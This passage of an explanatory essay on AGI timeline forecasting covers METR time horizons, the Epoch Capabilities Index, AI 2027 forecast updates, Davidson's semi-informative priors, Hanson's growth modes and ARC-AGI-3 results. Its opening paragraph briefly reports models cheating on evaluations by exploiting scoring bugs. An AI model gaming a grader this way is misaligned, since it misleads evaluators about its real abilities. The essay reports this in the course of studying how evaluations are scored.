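Evaluators must also decide how to score cheating, since a model can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for example by exploiting a bug. Counting such a run as a success credits the model with a skill it hasn't shown, but counting it as a failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. METR removed or rewrote some tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 partly because they were easy to game. The scoring problem is worst for models near the top of the suite's range, where a few long tasks largely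 determine the result.

The choice of success rate can also change how much progress appears to have been made. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, a few months later, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The 50% horizon had doubled, while the 80% horizon had barely changed. Some of this difference is probably due to noise in β, which METR fitted separately for each model. A shared β would keep the ratio between the two horizons fixed, and Nguyen and Fithian found that using one for all models predicts success better on 11 of 12 measures.

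### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score based on its results on many benchmarks, without timing any people. Like METR's method, it adapts item-response theory, which psychologists use to estimate a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. In simplified form, the model's expected score on a benchmark is

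σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

The benchmarks must overlap in the models tested on them. Suppose an old model and an intermediate one are tested on an easy benchmark, and the intermediate model and a new one are tested on a hard benchmark. The intermediate model's results show how much harder the second benchmark is, so the index can compare the old and new models even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. A trend can therefore continue after models score near the maximum on some benchmarks.

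In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The index covers a much broader set of tests than METR's and supports METR's finding of a faster trend, but the evidence isn't fully independent because many benchmarks also favour questions with answers that a computer can check. Anthropic's version of the index has also sped up, rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

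However, a point on the index has no meaning outside it, which Nguyen and Fithian describe as a trade-off of combining many benchmarks. Nobody knows what score would amount to AGI, whereas an AI that can do a month's work is easy to picture. *BRIDGE* (2026) aims to combine the advantages of both methods. It estimates the difficulty of tasks from models' performance, matches that scale to human times where these exist, and then predicts human times for new benchmarks without testing more people.

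### From a trend to a date

If a quantity grows exponentially, the time until it reaches a target is

time = doubling time × log₂(target / current value)

Kwa and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate that AI would reach a 50% horizon of one work month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The newer figures give an earlier date, spring 2027. One work month is 2.1 doublings above a 40-hour horizon, which would take about seven months at 3.6 months per doubling.

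But a one-month horizon isn't AGI, and forecasters don't agree on what horizon would be. Raising the target from a month to a working year of 2,000 hours adds 3.6 doublings, or 13 months. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds another eight months, assuming the fivefold gap between the two horizons that is typical of the 2025 data. The choice of target matters less when the trend is fast, but forecasters still have to use their judgement to choose one.

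The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses horizons to forecast a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder (AC). This is an AI whose coding help is so valuable that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give it up. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland had shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

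### Exponential or superexponential

These forecasts also depend on whether the doubling time stays constant. The original *AI 2027* timelines model gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months, then *n* doublings take

*D* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)) = 10*D* × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

The total never exceeds 10*D*, however large *n* becomes. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months. Raising the target a thousandfold, from ten doublings to twenty, adds only 10 months, compared with 45 months if the doubling time stays constant.

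In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized this feature in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Because the curve reaches infinity by a fixed date, the forecast depends very little on how capable AI is today, which is supposed to be its evidence. titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data poorly and that AI 2027 gave only weak reasons for choosing it. Lifland accepted some of the technical criticisms and revised the model, but defended the curve's general shape. An AI that matches people on tasks of any length has an infinite time horizon by METR's definition, so if such an AI is possible, the trend has to bend upwards at some point before it arrives.

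Lifland's argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the date depends on both. Early results fell below the curve in *AI 2027*. A commenter replying to tdo noted that the curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, when GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 27 minutes. However, the doubling time of the 50% horizon has fallen since 2024, as it would in superexponential growth. It would also fall if a new training method had caused a one-time shift to a faster but steady rate, and a few years of noisy data aren't enough to tell the two apart.

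### The uplift and revenue anchors

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead regarded these problems with their own model as "huge weaknesses". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an AC, and that disagreements over superexponential growth lead to vastly different predictions. They added two other ways to anchor the model, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue.

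Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's work. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the extrapolation uses uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently doubles the speed of coding at AI companies, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives a date of May 2028.

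The starting value is the hardest of these to pin down. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, in an internal survey of April 2026, gave answers that averaged 4, and they may well have overestimated. Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Date of the Automated Coder |
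|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The choice of target changes the forecast by only a few months, which is the authors' main reason for preferring uplift to horizons, but the disagreement between METR's experiment and Anthropic's survey changes it by 20 months. The doubling time also relies on the survey. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. The authors lengthen this to about 3.5 months because one of the models involved was unusually far above Anthropic's long-run trend, and Kokotajlo lengthens it further out of respect for colleagues who think progress is slower. Employees' exaggeration wouldn't distort the trend much if it stayed constant, but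 it could easily have grown along with their enthusiasm.

The revenue anchor uses AI companies' revenue to estimate how close they are to an AC. Revenue has an advantage over test results because it comes from customers who pay to use AI in real work. The April update noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year, equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months. Choosing the target is again difficult, because revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product.

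The authors found it "somewhat encouraging" that all three anchors lead to similar dates. The agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on the horizon method's peculiarities. But each anchor only sets the effective compute that an AC requires, and the same model then turns this requirement into a date, so an error elsewhere in the model would affect all three dates.

Each author weighted the anchors separately and then adjusted the result by judgement. Their August forecasts for the AC were:

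| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the dates later. The medians span just over two years, but the 90% dates span four decades, because Lifland and Halstead think the trends are much more likely to break. In November the group moved towards shorter timelines again, and Zvi Mowshowitz discusses that update in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than such extrapolations predict.

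## Reference classes and base rates

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped to write a school textbook with a team that expected to finish in about two years. One member, an expert on curricula, gave much the same estimate as everyone else. When Kahneman then asked him how similar teams had done, he said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this base rate but hadn't thought to use it in his own estimate. The book took eight years.

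The outside view estimates a project's chances from how often comparable projects succeeded. The standard argument for it is that it avoids two mistakes people make when they reason from the details of a project. The first is to think a plan is likely to work because each step is. If a route to AGI has five independent steps, and each has an 80% chance of working on schedule, the chance that all five do is only 33%. The second is to be too pessimistic, since someone who lists what today's AI can't do may overlook ways around each obstacle. However, AGI has never happened, so it has no base rate of its own.

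### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His method also works for something that has failed to happen every time. Suppose each year of research has the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI, and that at the outset every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Averaged over all values of *p*, it is

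∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 1)

By the same formula, the chance of *n* + 1 failures is 1 / (*n* + 2). Dividing this by the chance of *n* failures gives the chance that next year is also a failure, (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), so the chance of success next year is 1 / (*n* + 2).

AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 researchers had tried for 64 years without building AGI. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance of 16 more years of failure is 65/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%.

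*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) works through this calculation and rejects it. Applied in 1956, the rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and a forecast that starts out far too optimistic is still too optimistic after 64 years without success. The rule also depends on an arbitrary unit of time. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

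Laplace's rule leaves out background knowledge. People make a similar mistake when they guess that whatever has lasted a month will last about another month. That would be a poor forecast for a new building, because most buildings stand for much longer.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps the repeated trials but replaces the initial 50% with a first-trial probability, 1/*N*, which the forecaster chooses by looking at other technologies. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In his preferred version, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is 1 / (*N* + *n*), and the chance of success within the next *m* trials is

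*m* / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2. The chance of at least one success reaches 50% after the first *N* − 1 trials.

Davidson treats each calendar year as a trial, and his central choice for the first-trial probability is 1/300. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next year has dropped only to 1/364. The chance that the next 16 years all fail is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379. The chance of success within those 16 years is therefore 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

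Davidson distrusts the argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have been failing for so long. The failures make little difference to the forecast, since someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 64 years without it. In his framework, a forecast much below 5% for 2036 comes mainly from believing in 1956 that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. The first-trial probability affects the forecast far more than the failures do: 1/50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, 1/100 gives 9% and 1/1000 gives 1.5%.

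The forecaster also has to decide how firmly to hold the starting belief. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is like having seen one success in 300 attempts, which gives a forecast of 4.2%. Someone more confident in that probability could imagine ten successes in 3,000 attempts. The 64 real failures would then lower the estimate less, and the forecast would be 5.1%. Someone less confident could imagine half a success in 150 attempts, which gives 3.6%.

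The start date also has a modest effect. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, gives 4.8%. A sceptic might start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate work since civilisation began. That adds almost 7,000 failures and cuts the forecast to 0.2%, but technology barely changed in most of those years. Weighting each year by its economic growth makes the whole period before 1956 count as about 220 modern years and gives a forecast of 2.7%.

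Davidson used four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability:

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
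| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson lists 11 successful efforts in the reference class he trusts most, with a median duration of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he also gives a more conservative estimate. The data on mathematical conjectures, collected by AI Impacts, is the best available for any of the classes, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

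### Counting research and computation

A calendar year is a crude unit because far more AI research happens in a year now than in 1960. Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. The effective number of researchers across all fields in the US grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. At that rate, total research doubles about every 16.5 years, so the 299 years that give a 50% chance of AGI contain 18.2 doublings.

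AI research has grown faster, by about 11% a year on Davidson's central assumption. That gives 9.6 doublings by 2020 and another 2.4 by 2036. The formula gives the same result in doublings as in 1% steps, because only the proportions matter. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 2.4 / (18.2 + 9.6 + 2.4), or 8%.

His third definition is a 1% increase in the most computation used to develop a single AI system. To compare computation with research, he used the 44-fold efficiency gain that Hernandez and Brown measured in image recognition. That gain is about 5.5 doublings, and total AI research roughly doubled once in the same period. He therefore treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation, so the 18.2 doublings become 91.

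He starts the count at the computation that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, the total had doubled about 59 times. He expected the price of computation to fall another hundredfold by 2036, and considered two figures for the cost of the largest training run:

- At $100 million, computation doubles 11 more times, and the chance of AGI is 11 / (91 + 59 + 11), or 7%.
- At $100 billion, it doubles 21 more times, and the chance is 21 / (91 + 59 + 21), or 12%. (Davidson's more exact calculation gives 13%.)

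Both are well above 4% because computation has grown so quickly. By 2020, AI had been through 59 of the 91 doublings needed for a 50% chance, but only 64 of the 299 years. Davidson's central estimate for this method is even higher, at 15%, mostly because he gives half the weight to a late start date, which excludes most of the past failures.

Davidson combines all three definitions, allows a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give between 1% and 18% by 2036.

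### Growth modes and missing insights

The economist Robin Hanson used a different reference class, past transformations of the world economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted growth curves to estimates of world output over two million years. His preferred model has three modes of growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and industry is heading towards a doubling every 6.3 years. (The observed figure was about 15 years, which he attributes to an unfinished transition to industry.) Each mode in the model grows more than a hundred times faster than the one before.

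If a fourth growth mode speeds up growth by as much as earlier ones did, the economy will double every one to three weeks. Hanson's model is much less informative about when that mode will begin. He assumed that the industrial mode would multiply output by as much as an earlier mode had, which put the start of the next mode in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had passed by the time he revised the paper in 2000. A rival model that fits the data almost as well gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162 if the growth of animal brains counts as an earlier mode.

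According to the paper's abstract, the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson reasoned from the supply of investment and put the shift to fast growth about a century and a half away.

The forecast relies on very few transitions between growth modes, and the modes are open to doubt. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that growth may instead have accelerated continuously, as David Roodman's growth model assumes. A new mode also needn't come from AI. *Phase Transitions and AGI*, a later model that builds on Hanson's work, estimates how many times the economy will double before its next transformation. According to Epoch AI, turning this estimate into an AGI forecast requires judging separately whether AI would cause that transformation or soon follow it.

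Starting in 2012, Hanson also informally asked about a dozen experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Most said 5–10% of the way, and hardly any had noticed progress speeding up. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. The sample is tiny, there is no agreed measure of the distance, and the faster performance trends since 2024 are evidence against a constant pace.

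*New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the model's main assumption that AI progress depends on "fundamental advances in our understanding" that improve AI without using more resources. The group listed discoveries at least as important as LSTM, a neural-network design from the 1990s, and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945. The model combines that steady pace with a probability distribution for the share of necessary insights that researchers have already found.

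Epoch AI notes that the pace of insights could slow if researchers found the easy ones first, or quicken as more people join the field. The model also deliberately leaves out computation, which is a more serious problem. According to Epoch AI's later figures, growth in computation contributes slightly more to effective compute than better algorithms do, so a count of insights misses about half of what has driven recent progress.

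Epoch AI put the three models' forecasts side by side, filling in some values by interpolation:

| Model | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 20% |
| Insight-based model | 8% | 15% |
| *Phase Transitions and AGI* | 8% | 21% |

Cotra's model gives 47% and 78%. The outside-view models give lower probabilities because they leave a large chance that AGI takes several more centuries. The insight-based model doesn't reach 50% until after the year 3000.

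### The reference class problem

AGI belongs to several classes with different base rates, and forecasters can choose the one that gives the answer they want. A sceptic might add the class of past predictions about AI, while an enthusiast might prefer technologies on which the richest companies of their time were spending heavily. Even forecasters who agree on a class can reach very different estimates. The class that Davidson trusts most allows first-trial probabilities from 1/3000 to 1/50, which give probabilities of AGI by 2036 from 0.5% to 12%.

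A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* observed that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasts ten years ahead. If many such technologies each have a substantial chance, the method predicts an implausible number of revolutions. Davidson had anticipated this objection, so his table includes technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. He assumed that ten of them were transformative and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of those ten would arrive per decade. He put very little trust in the exact limit these assumptions give.

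Another commenter, on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, doubted that a "first trial" means anything and called the prior "useless". Davidson agrees that research isn't a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. He tested a version in which AGI needs several separate achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. If the chance of AGI within the first 100 years stays the same, requiring two achievements raises the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raises it to 6.9%. The unrealistic assumption therefore affects the forecast less than the choice of inputs does.

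His answer to the problem of choosing a class is to use several, weight them by relevance and publish the weights so that critics can change them. This doesn't remove the judgement, but inside-view forecasters also have to make such choices, as Cotra did when she weighted her six anchors. Evidence can then correct some bad choices. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives equal weight to three first-trial probabilities. The chance that each one gave to 64 failures is (*N* − 1) / (*N* + 63), and by Bayes' rule its weight changes in proportion to that chance:

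| First-trial probability | Weight in 1956 | Chance of 64 failures | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 33% | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 33% | 61% | 36% | 9% |
| 1/1000 | 33% | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

The new weights lower the average forecast for 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%, because the most optimistic prior has lost most of its weight. But 64 failures hardly distinguish 1/100 from 1/1000, so the relative weights of those two still depend largely on the forecaster's initial judgement.

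### Progress since 2021

Davidson describes his forecast as what someone might believe after going into isolation in 1956 and hearing, once a year, only how much research and computation had gone into AI and whether AGI had arrived. Knowing nothing about what AI systems can do, that person would see 2021 to 2025 mainly as five more failures. Davidson calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his forecast for 2036 would drop from 8.0% to 4.6%. The forecast therefore fell by almost half during a period of rapid progress, partly because fewer years remained.

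The growth in computation, however, raises the estimate. At Epoch AI's measured rate of 3.6-fold a year, computation doubles about nine times in the five years to the end of 2025, nearly as many times as Davidson's lower projection allowed for all 16 years to 2036. Another 11 years at that rate would add 20 more doublings. His formula then gives 20 / (91 + 59 + 9 + 20), or about 11% by 2036. This calculation is rough, and spending may not be able to grow that fast for so long.

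Even this version doesn't account for what the extra computation produced. Davidson warned that his framework is less useful when a project has clear precursors or when forecasters can measure steady progress towards a goal, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index are attempts to measure such progress, so there is more reason now than in 2021 to treat his forecast as only a starting point. The forecasting team Samotsvety moved to much earlier dates after its first AGI forecast in 2022, and Epoch AI attributes much of the change to a shift from outside-view to inside-view models.

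How far a forecaster moves from the starting estimate depends on how strongly recent progress indicates that AGI is near. Suppose a forecaster begins with a 5% chance of AGI by 2036. If the progress since 2021 was twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the forecast rises to about 10%. If it was ten times as likely, the forecast rises to 34%.

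## Reasoning from what a general agent needs

Some forecasters list the abilities that a general agent needs, check which ones AI systems already have, and predict that AGI will arrive when they expect developers to have supplied the rest. How much recent progress should change a forecast depends on whether today's systems lack anything essential. More of the same progress will lead to AGI if nothing is missing, but if the systems couldn't learn from experience, for example, they could keep improving at everything else and still fall short.

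The argument for this procedure is that a trend line can't show that a necessary ability is missing. For example, an index might average ten abilities, and a system might score 50% on nine of them and zero on the tenth, for an average of 45%. If the nine improve to 100%, the average rises to 90%, and anyone extending the line will expect 100% soon. But researchers may have no idea how to build the tenth ability, and if most jobs require it, the system still can't do those jobs.

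### Scoring the components

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) built a similar index in *A Definition of AGI*. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The tasks resemble those in human intelligence tests, such as working out which flat shape folds into a cube or recalling a story heard the day before. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10%, so a full score requires mastering all of them.

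| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
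| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. At that pace, a model would reach 95% in about September 2028. But a model that can't store new memories can't score more than 90%, and both models scored zero on storage.

Hendrycks and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the whole profile of scores and not just the total, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They also accept that other weights would be reasonable. Their definition leaves out specialised professional skills, and they don't offer the score as a predictor of automation. A system could therefore score 100% and still not meet the LEAP definition, which is about professional work.

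### What may be missing

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview that AGI was about a decade away. Both men stress continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. Developers freeze a model's parameters after training, so nothing from one session carries over to the next unless other software saves it. A new employee who forgot everything overnight would never become much more useful, however bright they were.

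Hendrycks and colleagues think developers have hidden this weakness by giving models very long context windows. A context window is the text a model can work with at once, and a long one may hold an entire codebase. But relying on the window is expensive, and they argue that it fails on tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience.

Yann LeCun thinks the main thing AI lacks is a world model, an internal simulation that lets an agent predict the results of its possible actions and plan by comparing them. He doubts that language models can acquire one by predicting text. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still rejected language models as a path to human-level intelligence. Some test results support him. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, a Meta benchmark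 that asks whether the events in a video are physically possible.

Gary Marcus has long argued that language models don't reason reliably. Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (November 2026) reported that the best model scored 54 on a test of factual recall and hallucination that runs from −100 to +100. This score only partly supports Marcus, because the test measures how much a model knows as well as how often it makes things up, and it doesn't test reasoning.

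When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises Marcus in turn for moving the goalposts. Marcus helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, but now refers to ten requirements from a bet, several of which seem to Forrester more like requirements for superintelligence. More generally, this approach cannot give a date for AGI if the list of required abilities can grow whenever AI systems acquire one of them.

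### Why the existing parts might be enough

Adam Khoja, another co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, worked with Laura Hiscott to turn it into a forecast. They sorted the gaps by the size of the advance needed to close each one. The smallest category is ordinary research and engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and a "paradigm shift" is comparable to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

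GPT-5 was 43 points short of 100%. Khoja and Hiscott think models can gain nearly all of these points through ordinary engineering, except the ten for long-term memory storage, which they expect to need a standard breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later noted that newer models had made him more confident.

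Their evidence is better for some gaps than for others. On a test of spatial reasoning, scores rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 70.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%. Ordinary work seems to be closing this gap. They had no such trend for intuitive physics, but expected general progress to help there too. For memory, they cite the industry's growing interest, including a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model might update its parameters while it reads. Such an idea makes a breakthrough more plausible but gives little indication of when it will happen.

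Others put less weight on any particular gap. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd describes current systems as superhuman at reading and recalling text and expert at coding tasks that take several hours. On the scale he uses, they count as "emerging" but not yet "competent" AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years.

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* observes that a new driver of progress has appeared every couple of years. On that view, a forecaster doesn't need to know how developers will solve each problem, because developers have kept finding ways to get more out of similar models through extra training, longer thinking and better tools, and may do so again. But the investment behind this progress can't keep growing at current rates much past 2030, so 80,000 Hours expects either AGI by around then or a marked slowdown.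 It also allows that AI may never master long, ill-defined work whose results are hard to check. Models were weaker at this kind of work in METR's latest tests.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, proposed calling a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* to do them. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short passage better than most experts could in a minute, and a one-month AGI would have to outdo them at projects that take a month. This definition makes generality a matter of degree. It doesn't list required abilities, so a lack of memory or planning matters only to the extent that it limits *t*.

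Ngo's *t*-AGI resembles METR's time horizon, but its standard is much broader. A model that completes week-long software tasks half the time isn't a one-week AGI if it does badly at week-long tasks in law or management. *t*-AGI also doesn't remove the problem of missing abilities. A model that can't learn from experience might progress smoothly from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take days, then stall on projects that take months, and forecasters couldn't predict the stall from its earlier progress.

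### Waiting for the last ingredient

The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg applied this kind of reasoning to whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. In his model, as Epoch AI describes it, an emulation needs four things: powerful enough hardware, a project that can afford it, a scanner with sufficient resolution, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. Sandberg gave each one a probability distribution over arrival dates, based partly on historical data and partly on his own judgement. A computer draws a date at random from each distribution, keeps the latest of the four, and repeats this many times. The model gives a 25% chance of whole brain emulation by 2050 and an 88% chance by 2100, with a median of 2064.

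If AGI depends on several advances, it will tend to arrive later than any one of them. Suppose it still needs only continual learning, a world model and reliable reasoning, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2035. If the dates are independent, the chance that all three have arrived is 0.5³, or 12.5%, by 2030 and 0.8³, or about 51%, by 2035. The median for AGI is therefore about 2035, five years later than the median for each advance.

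Independence is unrealistic because more money, computation or research talent would speed up all three ingredients. To represent this, suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each ingredient has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow, which still averages 50%. The chance of all three arriving by then is 0.8³ = 51% in the fast case and 0.2³ = 0.8% in the slow one, for an average of 26%. The table repeats the calculation for 2035, using chances of 95% and 65%, and for 2045, using 99% and 91%.

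| By the end of | Each ingredient | All three, independent | All three, correlated | All three from one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 12.5% | 26% | 50% |
| 2035 | 80% | 51% | 57% | 80% |
| 2045 | 95% | 86% | 86% | 95% |

Correlation doubles the chance of AGI by 2030 but hardly changes the chance by 2045. Sandberg's model leaves it out by treating the four dates as independent. Epoch AI objects that better scanners, for example, would probably speed up neuroscience. Allowing for that would make early dates more likely. Epoch AI's staff also gave the model very little weight as a forecast of AGI, since AGI may not require copying a brain at all. At most, the model suggests a late limit on AGI's arrival in case other routes fail.

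The result also depends on how many ingredients the forecaster divides the problem into. Splitting each of the three ingredients into two, and giving each of the six an 80% chance by 2035, lowers the estimate that assumes independence from 51% to 26%, though nothing about the technology has changed. An ingredient that nobody has thought of would make AGI arrive later than the calculation implies, and a way of doing without one of the listed ingredients would make it arrive earlier.

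### ARC-AGI as a test

Forecasters can check such arguments against the ARC-AGI benchmarks, because their designers built them around abilities that AI systems seemed to lack. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs them, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Versions 1 and 2 tested whether models could reason about something unfamiliar. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 85.0% on version 2, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

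Even on these puzzles, it wasn't clear which ability the models lacked. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic. The models then did much worse, though people would hardly notice the change. The models may have been struggling with perception rather than reasoning.

Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. A player has to explore, discover the rules, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. These abilities are close to LeCun's list of what language models lack. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions the player takes compared with people new to the game. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

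GPT-5.5, which had done so well on version 2, scored 0.43%, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports. Its progress on the older puzzles had given no hint of this failure, much as the argument from missing ingredients predicts. But the gap didn't last:

| 2026 | Model | Score on version 3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
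| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

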